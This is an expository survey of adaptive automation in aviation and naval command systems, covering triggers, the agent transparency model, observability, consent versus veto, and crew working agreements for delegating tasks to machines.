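# Adaptive automation whose reasoning operators can see and whose freedom to act they can adjust

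## Automation that changes how much it does

Adaptive automation takes tasks over from a person, or hands them back, while the work is going on. Engineers have studied it mainly for people whose workload varies widely, such as pilots, naval command crews and the controllers of uncrewed vehicles. One example is the Communications Scheduler, a system for soldiers that Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*. When its measurements suggest that a soldier's workload is high, the scheduler takes over sorting incoming messages. It changes their order and stops presenting each one on arrival, leaving the soldier to open them when there is time. The scheduler does this without being asked, which is its appeal but also a problem, because a soldier who has not noticed the change could take a quiet screen to mean that nobody is calling.

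Task allocation is the division of tasks between human and machine at a given moment. In static automation, designers fix this allocation in advance. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the U.S. Army, describes an ordinary autopilot as static because, once the pilot switches it on, it keeps the same share of the flying until the pilot intervenes. An adaptive system changes the allocation by running a loop, which *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues) divides into three steps. First, the system monitors signals such as heart rate, pupil size, gaze and the phase of flight. Next, a model uses those signals to estimate the operator's state, such as workload or fatigue. Finally, when the estimate nears a threshold, the system switches some automation on or off to bring the operator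 back into a target zone. The condition that sets off this change is called the trigger.

### Where the idea came from

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained a now famous list of what people and machines each do better. Designers used such lists to fix the division of work before anyone operated the system. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), several of whom took part in the field's move away from this approach, describe it in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*. Peter Hancock credits William Rouse with the first systematic treatment of adaptation between people and machines at the level of behaviour. In 1976 Rouse wrote about matching task demands to the operator's capacity, and in 1988 he defined "adaptive aiding" as help that comes "only at those points in time when human performance needs support".

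Hancock came from physiology. In 1985 he, Mark Chignell and a third colleague proposed that a system could use the operator's bodily signals to redistribute tasks. In 1987 and 1988 he and Chignell argued that deviations from expected performance could serve as the measure of workload. The idea needed experiments, and a U.S. Navy programme on "intelligent cockpits" paid for many of them. Mark Scerbo's 1996 definition of adaptive automation still holds: the level of automation, or the number of systems under automation, can change in real time.

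Practice has lagged well behind. Feigh and colleagues judged in 2012 that most adaptive systems were still experimental, mainly because machines had trouble detecting their users' state. Researchers are still working on that problem. The U.S. Army's *USAARL researchers help aviators fight fatigue* describes a programme to monitor pilots' physiology and predict lapses. Adaptive automation is one possible use of those predictions.

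### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can do a great deal at one stage and nothing at another, so how much it does has to be specified for each stage.

*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes one example in detail, the work of a warship's command centre. The crew's software represents every outside ship, aircraft or missile as a "track". Gathering means merging sensor readings into a track. Analysis means establishing what type of craft it is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and how much danger it poses. Then somebody has to decide whether to use force, and a person or machine has to apply it. A navy might fully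 automate the merging but leave the decision to use force entirely to people.

Each stage also has a level of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does and how much human approval it needs. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea vehicles, has ten levels. De Greef and Arciszewski use four. In their design, the machine continuously builds its own picture of every track, in parallel with the crew. At the lowest level, the operator can open that picture with a click and use it as advice. At the second, the machine compares its picture with the operator's and flags the discrepancies. At the third, it acts on its own picture but alerts the operator, who can step in. At the highest, it takes over the task entirely. The system adapts by moving tracks between levels, since the operator's workload falls when they have fewer tracks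 to handle for a given task.

Researchers often speak of the "degree" of automation, which rises when the machine has more authority or works at later stages, closer to action. These scales are convenient, but Feigh and colleagues point out that they leave out responsibility (who answers for the outcome) and authority (who may determine how the work proceeds). A change of level can leave operators responsible for a result while the machine constrains how they reach it. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued in 2007 that real tasks break down into subtasks, each of which may call for a different amount of automation, so one system can operate at several levels at once. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the harsher criticism that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that their predictions often fail to match what researchers observe in real work. It is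 therefore safer to use levels to describe a design than to predict how its operator will perform.

### Who starts the change

In adaptive automation the machine starts a change in the level of automation, while in adaptable automation the human does, as when a pilot raises the level for a busy phase of flight and lowers it afterwards. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes hybrid systems, in which the human and the machine share this power by suggesting and approving changes. For example, the machine might propose to take a task and the human accept, or the other way round. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for Apache helicopters, worked somewhat like this, since pilots could negotiate with the automation over who would do which flight task. A scheme that Barnes and Grossman drew up in 1985 for electronic warfare required the operator's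 approval for ordinary changes but not for emergency ones.

An adaptable system gives the operator the extra job of adjusting the automation, at the moment when there is least time for it. De Greef and Arciszewski think an overloaded operator would very likely neglect this job. An adaptive system spares the operator the job but makes changes that nobody asked for. Experiments comparing the two directly have had mixed results.

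Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In a 2001 taxonomy, Scerbo reserved "adaptive" for systems in which both the user and the machine can start changes. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 empirical studies in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* and found that "explicit" and "implicit" automation are also used inconsistently. Some researchers use the words for adaptable and adaptive systems, others for two kinds of adaptive system. Readers therefore need to check who could start a change in each study, whatever label it uses.

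### What sets off a change

De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish five kinds of trigger. The simplest is a critical event, an incident that endangers the mission. For example, the machine steps in if a track comes within a set distance of the ship and the crew have still not identified it. This can be useful even when the operator is not overloaded, since he or she may have been looking at something else. The weakness of such a rule is that it ignores how well the operator is coping, as Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues explain in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*.

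Automation can adjust how much it does when operator performance falls. Laboratories usually give participants a secondary task and treat a falling score on it as a sign of overload. However, nobody can add an artificial task to a working command centre, and the real tasks are hard to score as they happen because the true situation is often unknown until later.

Physiological signals avoid the need for a score. Bailey and colleagues used a system that reads an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and computes an engagement index from the power in three frequency bands:

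engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The system calculates the index over a 20-second window and updates it every two seconds. When the index shifts, the system switches a tracking task, one of several the participant performs at once, between manual and automatic. This method has two drawbacks. The body takes time to react to load, so the reading comes late, and a reading that indicates strain may come from someone who is working harder but still performing well.

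Earlier experiments with this system had found better manual tracking. Bailey and colleagues ran a stricter test with 40 students. For half, their own EEG triggered the switches. Each of the others was paired with someone in that half and got the same switches at the same times, regardless of their own EEG. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, though participants prone to complacency had a better grasp of the situation when their own EEG triggered the switches. With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on performance, but the result is a reason not to assume that a physiological trigger switches the automation at the right moments.

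Another approach estimates workload from a model of the operator. The tool WinCrew does this moment by moment, using the theory that people have separate pools of attention and that tasks interfere when they draw on the same one. Such models are approximations, and software that relies on them often has to infer which task the person is doing, because constantly asking would add to the person's workload.

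The remaining kind of trigger is a combination. De Greef and Arciszewski pair operator performance with a model of task load, and keep a separate mechanism for critical events, so that one ambiguous reading does not determine whether the automation changes. Few researchers had tried that pairing when they wrote. A combined trigger is harder to explain to the operator, because no single reading accounts for the change.

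Switching automation off deserves as much thought as switching it on, but Feigh and colleagues complain that it has received less. They cite aviation accidents in which an autopilot disengaged when the crew did not expect it.

### The problems adaptation was meant to solve

Overload is dangerous for operators, but so is too little work, because their attention slips. People who supervise a machine through a computer face both problems. Their workload ranges from light and boring in routine operation to extremely demanding when action is critical, according to a National Academies Press volume. Adaptive systems are therefore supposed to hand tasks back to operators in quiet periods. Saghafian and colleagues explain that this guards against boredom, complacency and loss of skill.

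Automation can also reduce operators' situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defines as having three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Wickens, in his part of the history by Hancock and colleagues, attributes this loss to two causes. Complacent operators stop checking, which harms perception. Operators also remember actions less well when they did not generate them themselves, which harms understanding. Neither problem matters much until the automation fails and the human has to step in.

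Johnson (2025) summarises the research as showing that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload but weakens awareness and recovery from failure. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this pattern to felling trees: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The strength of the trade-off is open to dispute. Wickens and four colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2010, and Wickens reads the result as evidence that more automation need not worsen the response to failure. Feigh and colleagues cite the same analysis as evidence that it does, and add that situation awareness mediates the effect. Both readings can hold if the effect depends on what the operator still knows when the failure comes. An experiment by David Kaber and colleagues offers some support for this. When they added sounds and visual cues to the adaptive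 automation of a remotely operated rover, operators performed better and lost less awareness.

Adaptation may make automation more surprising to operators. Operators learn how a machine behaves in each of its modes, so an unannounced change of mode leaves them expecting the wrong behavior. An adaptive system changes mode more often than a static one, and does so without being asked. Feigh and colleagues list as an open question whether designers can avoid the resulting confusion at all.

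People also misjudge when to use automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two errors their standard names, misuse for relying on automation too much and disuse for leaving it idle when it would help. Disuse is common, and Bailey and colleagues cite studies in which operators overwhelmingly preferred to keep manual control of tasks that a machine could have done. A machine that automatically changes how much it does can get around this reluctance, but it doesn't teach operators when their reluctance is justified. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means using the machine whenever it gives the better result and only then.

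The human operator usually still takes the blame when automation changes how much it does. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still holds them responsible for what the system does. Operators in that position need to be able to tell which tasks have moved and why, and to move them back or prevent the next move. Both take attention, which the automation is meant to save. For each design, designers therefore have to decide what the operator must see and what the operator must be able to change.

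## What the operator needs to see

Observability is how well the operator can tell what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name it as one of two properties that designers have to build into automation from the start. The other is that people can redirect the machine when they see a need to. Christoffersen and Woods want operators to see the machine's activity in relation to the state of the process it is working on. On a warship, an indicator reading "automatic identification on" is not enough, because the operator also needs to know which tracks the machine has taken on and how far it has got with them.

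More data on the screen does not guarantee observability. The Communications Scheduler could show a soldier his heart rate, the length of the message queue and a list of every reordering, and he might still think that nobody was calling. He would learn more from a single line, "7 messages held, none marked urgent". Showing changes as well as current readings also helps. According to Christoffersen and Woods, as cited by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, operators who see a machine's state change can anticipate what comes next and spot abnormal patterns quickly.

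*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines predictability as acting in a way that others can reasonably rely on when they plan their own actions. An ordinary autopilot can be predictable even with a blank panel, because it does the same thing every time. An adaptive system that responds to the pilot's pulse is harder to learn because pilots cannot feel where the limit is, so the display has to make up for that. Researchers disagree about whether observability includes the machine's next step. Christoffersen and Woods include it, whereas *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) uses "observability" for progress on the task and "predictability" for future intentions. The broader usage suits adaptive automation better, because an operator who knows that the machine has a task, but not that it is about to hand it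 back, will be surprised when it does.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues, who work on fleets of emergency-response drones, warn that a static snapshot of the system is out of date within seconds. They want a continually updated view of the present, plus a historical view for exploring why the machine made an earlier decision. The historical view comes too late for someone deciding whether to take a task back now, but it could help a crew choose better limits before the next mission.

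### Explaining advice and explaining a takeover

Suppose a navigation aid displays the message "Turn left: storm ahead". The pilot can check this against the weather radar and ignore it if the storm has moved. Now suppose the aid has started steering by itself and displays "Navigation automatic: workload above limit". The pilot can't use the radar to judge this takeover, and instead has to know what the system measured, what the limit is and whether the measurement was right.

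The storm message illustrates advice transparency, which means displaying the reasons for a machine's recommendation about the task itself. The workload message illustrates allocation transparency, which means displaying the reasons for who does which task. A system can provide one without the other. For example, a navigation aid might display detailed reasons for every turn but not the reason it is steering. The omission is easy to miss because a display with so many reasons seems transparent.

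The two kinds of reason also call for different responses. A pilot who disagrees with the advice can fly straight on, but one who disagrees with the takeover has to get the task back and may want to change the limit so that the same thing doesn't happen again.

Research on transparency has concentrated on machines' plans and recommendations. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the 17 experiments in their review by whether people responded to the machine's proposals, supervised it, or only monitored it. They had no separate category for taking a task over or giving it back. Designers of adaptive automation therefore have to borrow a framework built for a related problem.

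### The agent transparency model

The framework that researchers used most often in those experiments comes from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, start from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and ask what an interface must convey for an operator to perceive, understand and anticipate what an "agent" does. An agent here means software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Their answer also has three levels:

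- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints that the agent takes into account.
- Level 3 covers the agent's projections: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Chen and colleagues had an agent's plans in mind, such as a robot's choice of route. The levels also apply to changes in task allocation if the change itself is treated as the "action". In a hypothetical case, a warship's operator is identifying tracks in two sectors when the machine takes over the northern one. The figures below are invented.

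| Level | What the operator needs to know about the change | Possible display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who has the task now, and in what mode | North: machine identifies and alerts you. South: you identify. |
| 2 | What triggered the change, and which limit it crossed | Unidentified tracks: 14. Limit: 10. |
| 3 | What change to expect next, and how certain it is | North returns to you when the count stays below 7, probably in 5 to 10 minutes. |

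In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not require transparency levels to do so, and suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. In the northern sector, levels 1 and 3 could therefore be enough during an attack. The operator would know which tasks she still has to do and roughly when the others will return to her. She would need level 2 to tell whether the takeover was a mistake.

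Chen and colleagues' model places uncertainty at level 3, with the predictions. For adaptive automation, the model also needs to include uncertainty about the measurement that triggered the change. That measurement may be at least as uncertain as the predictions, particularly when it estimates someone's mental state from brain activity or pupil size. A display that shows a margin of error for the predicted return time but not for the workload reading could hide the weakest part of the decision.

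Four years later, Chen, Lakhmani and four colleagues revised the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). Information in the original model flows from the agent to the operator, and the revision adds a flow from the operator to the agent. It also adopts the researcher Joseph Lyons's idea that an agent should convey which tasks belong to the human, which belong to the machine and which need both. This is the closest the model comes to allocation transparency, although an operator who knows how the work is divided may still not know why the division has just changed.

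The two-way flow matters because the operator often has information the machine lacks. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the example of an agent that bases a plan on three constraints. A person who has read an intelligence report may know that one no longer matters and can tell the agent to ignore it, but only if the agent has shown which constraints it used. Similarly, in the northern sector, if the operator can see that the machine counted 14 unidentified tracks, she can point out that nine are fishing boats she has already dismissed but not yet labelled. That leaves five, well below the limit, so there is no longer a reason for the takeover.

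The revised model also links the levels. When an agent changes its plan, its reasoning and projections change too, and when a projection fails, the agent has to plan again. A display therefore has to update all three levels together. Suppose the machine keeps the northern sector for a new reason, such as a fast-approaching aircraft, but the screen still shows the old track count. The operator then sees correctly what the machine is doing (level 1) but is misled about why (level 2).

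### Two meanings of "transparent"

Engineers also use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the two senses "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". Seeing-into transparency lets the operator observe a machine's workings, while seeing-through transparency keeps the operator from noticing the machine at all. For example, someone operating a remote robot arm wants to feel as if their own hands were doing the work, so a designer removes delays and improves the feedback.

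Both are reasonable goals, but they can conflict in adaptive automation. A designer who aims for seamless changes of control may build a system that takes over so smoothly that nobody notices. The soldier with the quiet message screen has this problem. It helps to apply the two senses to different parts of the system. The pilot of a remote aircraft may want the control link to be invisible, so that the aircraft responds as if the pilot were on board. But the pilot still needs to notice when software starts to correct the steering, because otherwise he will mistake the software's skill for his own and be surprised when the corrections stop.

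### Unnoticed lights and unreadable logs

If a small light correctly shows that the machine has control but nobody notices it, Cleland-Huang and colleagues would probably call this a failure to direct attention, which they list separately from observability. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) also put the two under different headings in *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. Johnson and colleagues take a broader view of observability that includes the other party's ability to observe and interpret the signal, so on their view the unnoticed light is a failure of observability too.

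The broader view is better here because what the operator knows determines whether she steps in at the right moment. Separating what the screen shows from what she knows still has some use for diagnosis, since a missing indicator and an overlooked one need different repairs. Adding a second light would probably not fix the overlooked one. To establish observability, designers have to stop operators in the middle of a task and ask who is handling which tracks, because inspecting the screen is not enough.

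A log that accurately records every reading, limit and change might take ten minutes to read. An operator with 20 seconds to decide whether to take back the northern sector cannot use it, so it adds nothing to observability then, though it could be very useful at the end of the watch. Observability therefore depends on the time available as well as on the display, so a screen that works in a slow industrial process may be useless in a cockpit.

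### The displayed reason has to be the real cause

A display can also give a wrong reason that is plausible and easy to read. Suppose the machine takes the northern sector because an unidentified aircraft has come within a set distance of the ship, but the message reads "workload high". The operator has been busy, so she believes it. She works through her backlog and expects to get the sector back, but the machine keeps it because the aircraft is still close. She has wasted her effort and learned a false rule about the system, which she may apply again.

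This display fails at level 2, which concerns the actual reasoning behind an action. It may be worse than a display that gives no reason, since an operator who knows she doesn't know the cause can look for it. The display can deceive operators without anyone intending it to. Programmers might write the switching rule in one part of the software and the messages in another, then change the rule and forget to update the messages. A designer might also choose "workload high" because it sounds more polite than "you appear to be tired".

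One way to check a displayed reason is to replay the moment in a simulator with the stated condition removed and everything else unchanged. If the machine still takes the task, that condition did not make the difference. This check can mislead when two conditions hold and either would have been enough, because removing just one changes nothing and makes it look irrelevant. The tester then has to remove both, and the display should name both. When the machine takes the task only if two conditions hold together, a message naming just one passes the check but gives the operator only part of the rule.

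A short reason can still be accurate. "Workload high" fairly summarises a rule that combines several measures of workload, provided that lowering the workload would return the task to the operator. With simple rules, designers can ensure that the message is accurate by generating it from the same values that the switching rule compares with its limits. This is much harder with systems that have no explicit rule, including language models, whose stated reasoning may not match what produced their behaviour.

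Displaying the real cause is awkward when the trigger is the operator's own condition. A system that takes over because it estimates that a pilot is tired has to display that estimate. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a similar display in a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad, which shows its estimate of what the soldiers are doing. They argue that people can correct a machine's mistaken estimate of them only if they can see it. For example, a pilot whose eyes have been still for a minute may have been studying a chart, and can tell the system so if it displays an estimate that the pilot is tired.

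The wording should make clear that the figure is an estimate. If the pilot is wide awake, "You are tired" is false, but "Estimated fatigue above limit" is still accurate, because the estimate caused the switch. Even so, the display might worry or annoy the pilot, which could alter the signals the system measures, and it might tempt a pilot who wants to keep control to learn how to look alert. Observability requires only that the pilot can see the estimate. It is no reason to show the estimate to the pilot's employer, and a pilot who expects the employer to see it has a good reason to turn the sensors off.

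### Why more information can cost more than it gives

Every item on a display takes attention to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as designers added information, though they thought the machine could offset some of this by calculating things for the operator, such as a plan's chance of success. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that added information could raise or lower workload, because reading it takes effort, but so does working out what the machine is doing without it. Explanations have raised workload in some experiments, lowered it in others and made little difference in the rest.

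Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the trade-off a mathematical form. They call everything that an explanation could mention X, the thing that the person needs to predict Y, and the simplified explanation that the person receives Z. The best explanation is the one that maximises

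I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits the explanation carries about what the person needs to predict. The second, complexity, is the number of bits it carries about all the underlying detail. The number β sets how heavily complexity is penalized. When β is zero, showing everything carries no penalty. As β rises, the best explanation merges more cases that lead to the same prediction.

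Extra detail can make a display worse than a blank screen. Suppose an adaptive system can be in eight equally likely states, and in four of them it will return a task within the next minute. The operator wants to know only whether the task is about to come back, which is one bit of information. A display that identifies the exact state carries three bits, of which one is useful, and scores 1 − 3β. A display that shows only "returning soon" or "not yet" scores 1 − β. If β is 0.5, the detailed display scores −0.5, the simple one scores 0.5, and a blank screen scores zero.

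Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match anything people experience. In one online experiment, completed by 51 people, participants planned a path across a five-by-five grid whose squares carried different rewards. They saw a simplified map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards. Others were equally complex but grouped squares by an irrelevant property, such as their column, and so predicted the rewards badly. A second experiment, completed by 47 people, used colours instead of grid positions. After each puzzle, participants ranked the features that determined the reward, planned their best path, and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

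People clearly understood more when the simplified map predicted the rewards well. As prediction error rose, they ranked the features less accurately, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.97 across the four sets of rewards. The link between complexity and workload was weaker. It was positive in all four sets but statistically significant in only one, where the correlation was 0.53. When the researchers pooled the data within each experiment and allowed for differences between individuals, the link was significant in both experiments. The maps that grouped squares by column are the most instructive for designers, because they show that an explanation can be as complex as a good one but teach people much less.

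These puzzles had no time limit and concerned rewards rather than changes of control, so the results do not establish how many words to put on a cockpit display. They do support counting complexity against an explanation. In adaptive automation, complexity is likely to matter most when the system takes over tasks from an overloaded operator, because she then has the least attention to spare for an explanation, which amounts to a high β. When the system returns tasks in a quiet period, β is low and she can read more. This is a reason to keep the takeover message very short, naming the task and the trigger, and to make the details available once things have calmed down.

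Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended changes of route. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", participants who knew little about the alternative route were less inclined to accept its recommendations uncritically. Adding the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", removed most of that benefit. The researchers suspect that participants found the time hard to interpret, which is understandable, since fog reported an hour ago may have lifted.

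Where the information appears also affects how much effort it takes to use. In the grid experiment, Sanneman and colleagues drew the simplified map on the same grid that participants had to cross, and people with better maps planned better paths. In the colour experiment, participants had to carry the information over from a separate chart, and the link between explanation quality and path quality was not significant. The researchers suggest that this extra step and lucky guesses may both have contributed. For the warship, the extra step would be a reason to mark the machine's tracks on the tactical picture and put the trigger beside them, instead of listing both in another window.

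Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for sufficient rather than maximum observability, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The right amount depends on what the operator can do with it. An operator who can move the limit needs to know where it is, but the exact limit is of little use to one who can only accept a takeover or switch the whole system off.

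## What the operator can adjust

Adjustability is how far the operator can change what the machine may do, when it may do it and what approval it needs. An off switch provides very little adjustability. Suppose the machine has taken over the warship's northern sector and is labelling everything correctly except fishing boats. With only an off switch, the operator must either put up with the wrong labels or take back the whole sector. If she could exclude fishing boats, the machine would stop mislabelling them and could keep labelling everything else.

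She would then be changing the machine's permitted range, which is the set of tasks, objects and conditions in which it may act, with the approval each requires. People often describe such a change as "more" or "less" automation, as though the machine had a single dial. In fact there are several separate things to set:

| Control | Possible setting on the warship |
|---|---|
| Task | The machine may identify tracks but not assess how dangerous they are. |
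| Objects | It may handle surface ships but not aircraft. |
| Stage | It may work out an identity but not enter it in the crew's picture. |
| Approval | It must ask before it labels anything hostile. |
| Trigger limit | It takes over when more than 10 tracks are unidentified. |
| Duration | The permission ends with this watch. |
| Exceptions | It may never handle a track within 20 nautical miles. |

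"Less automation" could therefore mean very different work for the operator. One operator might let the machine identify only half the tracks and identify the rest herself. Another might let it identify every track but require approval for each one, and spend the watch answering requests.

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes three dimensions of delegation: the breadth of the task, the authority that comes with it, and the resources it covers. An assistant told only "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more freedom than one told which website to use and what kind of flight to book. The boss can separately decide whether to approve the itinerary before the assistant books it, and how much the assistant may spend. A commander might let software use the company's own drone freely but require it to ask before using the battalion's.

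### Consent and veto

Under consent, the machine acts only after the operator approves. Under veto, it acts unless she stops it in time. Both have the same result when she answers promptly, but if she is busy or hasn't noticed the request, the machine leaves the job undone under consent and goes ahead unchecked under veto.

A designer can choose between them by comparing the costs of those two outcomes. Let p be the probability that the machine's proposal is wrong, W the cost of carrying out a wrong proposal, and D the cost of failing to carry out a right one. For requests that nobody answers, veto does less harm when

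p × W < (1 − p) × D

Suppose one proposal in 100 is wrong. If a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as missing a right one, the left side is 0.2 D and the right side is 0.99 D, so veto is better. If it does 200 times as much harm, the left side is 2 D and consent is better. A wrong label on a ferry is usually easy to correct, so labelling is a candidate for veto. Firing on the ferry is irreversible, which favours consent. The value of p should come from busy periods, when requests are most likely to go unanswered and the machine may also be less accurate.

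Miller divides authority more finely, into seven grades from "full" to "none". His "approval" grade matches consent. His "override" grade resembles veto, except that the machine may start at once unless a waiting period has been agreed. Without that wait, the operator can interrupt an action but not prevent it from starting, and Miller warns that the interruption might come too late or destabilise the system.

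Researchers use the words inconsistently, so it helps to check what happens when the operator does nothing. De Greef and Arciszewski use "consent" for the level at which their machine only flags disagreements with the crew's picture. *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation* (Goodrich and Boer, 2003), a study of cruise control for cars, uses "management by consent" for automation that switches itself off at a limit it has made clear to the driver, and "management by exception" for automation that runs until the driver ends it. In that study, both terms describe who stops the automation, not whether it needed permission to act.

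### Working agreements on a warship

Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, let the crew decide in advance how far the machine may adapt, through what they call working agreements. Each agreement sets a lower and an upper bound on the level of automation, and the machine can change the level only within those bounds. This is meant to stop the machine from taking over responsibilities that the crew never intended to give up.

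The agreements can be precise because the system divides work by object as well as by task. De Greef and Arciszewski found it difficult to divide the work by task alone. The crew identifies each track in turn, for example, so handing over "identification" means handing over every track, from a ferry to a suspicious jet.

In a hypothetical agreement, the crew sets bounds on the machine's role in identification. For neutral ships, the machine's role can range from flagging disagreements to acting alone. For suspect aircraft, it can only advise or flag. When the operator is overloaded, the machine can take over identifying neutral ships completely, but it can't label a suspect aircraft for her, however busy she gets. In quiet periods, after it has handed the neutral ships back, the lower bound keeps it flagging disagreements about them, so she still has a check on her own work.

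De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx published an evaluation of the approach in 2010. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* describes a trial with eight naval officers in a realistic simulated command centre, and reports an "overall efficiency effect of 60%", rising to 65% in the more complicated asymmetrical scenarios. The abstract does not define efficiency, so a reader could easily take 60% to mean that much less work or that many fewer errors.

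De Greef and Arciszewski describe what is very probably the same trial, and their account suggests the most likely meaning of the 60% figure. Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes, some in traditional naval warfare and others in anti-smuggling operations with a possible terrorist attack. The software logged how many tracks each person handled and how quickly they reacted to the machine's signals. The 60% therefore probably describes how much work the officers got through, or how fast, and does not show that they identified tracks more accurately. The participants' ratings of workload and trust did not differ between the adaptive and non-adaptive versions.

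The help may still have affected the officers' load, even though their ratings did not change. In the runs without adaptation, the smuggling scenarios produced slower reactions and longer backlogs than the traditional ones, but the officers rated both equally demanding. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept their workload comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and leaving other contacts unidentified. One officer admitted that he should have given the top rating for much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

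The trial also can't show whether the working agreements themselves helped, because it compared a system that adapts with one that doesn't. The benefit might have been just as large if designers had fixed the system's limits and given the crew no say. To find out, researchers would need to give two groups the same adaptive system and let only one group set its limits.

### An agreement for 40 tracks

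An invented example shows how much an agreement can change the operator's work. Her radar picture contains 40 tracks, with 28 labelled civil, 9 friendly and 3 unknown. New sensor data arrive for all of them, and each label must be confirmed or changed. If each label takes one decision, she makes 40 decisions under full manual control.

Under her working agreement, the machine updates the civil tracks without asking, updates the friendly ones subject to her veto, and leaves the unknown ones to her. She now has to make only three decisions, or 12 if she also checks the nine friendly updates.

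She can check them all only if the alerts leave her enough time. Suppose all nine arrive together, each gives her 20 seconds to object, and each takes five seconds to read. She can check four before the time runs out, and the other five updates take effect unread. Those five tracks are in effect fully automated, although they are still set to veto. A longer window or staggered alerts would help, if the updates can wait.

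Counting decisions also overstates how much work the agreement saves. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, expect friendly and neutral tracks to need only routine skill, while unknown ones need deliberate reasoning. If a routine track takes five seconds and an unknown one takes a minute, full manual control takes 365 seconds. The agreement removes more than 90% of the required decisions but only cuts the time by about half, to 180 seconds. If the operator checks all nine friendly updates, the total rises to 225 seconds.

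A more serious weakness is that the machine's freedom depends on the labels. If the machine assigned them, a hostile aircraft that it mistook for an airliner falls into the group that nobody checks. The operator hears that such an aircraft may be in the area, so she narrows the agreement. The machine may now handle a civil track only while the track keeps to its air lane and stays more than 20 nautical miles from the ship. Six of the 28 civil tracks fail this test and come back to her. She then puts the friendly tracks under consent as well.

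| Arrangement | Machine alone | Machine, subject to veto | Operator must decide or approve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full manual control | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Original agreement | 28 | 9 | 3 |
| Civil tracks narrowed | 22 | 9 | 9 |
| Friendly tracks also under consent | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The new conditions on civil tracks depend on behaviour that the radar can measure, so they still work when the label is wrong. They require six extra decisions from her. Putting the friendly tracks under consent adds nine more and does nothing about the false airliner, though it may still be worthwhile if she distrusts the friendly labels. The phrase "tightening up the automation" is too vague to distinguish these two changes.

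### Delegating by plays

A working agreement is a standing rule for whatever situations arise. An operator with a particular job in mind may find it easier to name the job. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman borrow the idea of a sports team's playbook, in which a short name stands for a plan that every player knows. The operator calls a play, and the machine works out the details within any constraints she adds. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

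The method requires the operator and the machine to share a model of how large tasks divide into smaller ones. Miller gives the example of a play named "Overfly target", which sends an aircraft to photograph something. Its parts include getting an aircraft into the air, flying it to the target and taking the picture. Flying to the target divides further into legs between waypoints. A busy operator can call the whole play and let the software choose the aircraft and the route. If she cares about the route, she can command each leg herself. She can also call the whole play and add one constraint, such as avoiding a valley.

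The operator can also vary how much approval the software needs for each part of a task. In Miller's example, the software needs approval to get an aircraft airborne, has full authority to fly it to the target, and may only recommend how to take the photograph. To describe such mixtures, Miller and Parasuraman redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to tasks.

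According to Miller, early playbook systems let the operator choose how broad a task to delegate but mostly kept the approval arrangement the same. The software made a plan within her constraints and submitted it before or during execution. In a 2005 paper, Miller proposed making authority and resources separate settings, with defaults for some tasks. For example, a policy might require human approval for every weapons release. Other tasks leave no choice, because a person may be unable to inspect individual flight-control commands before they take effect.

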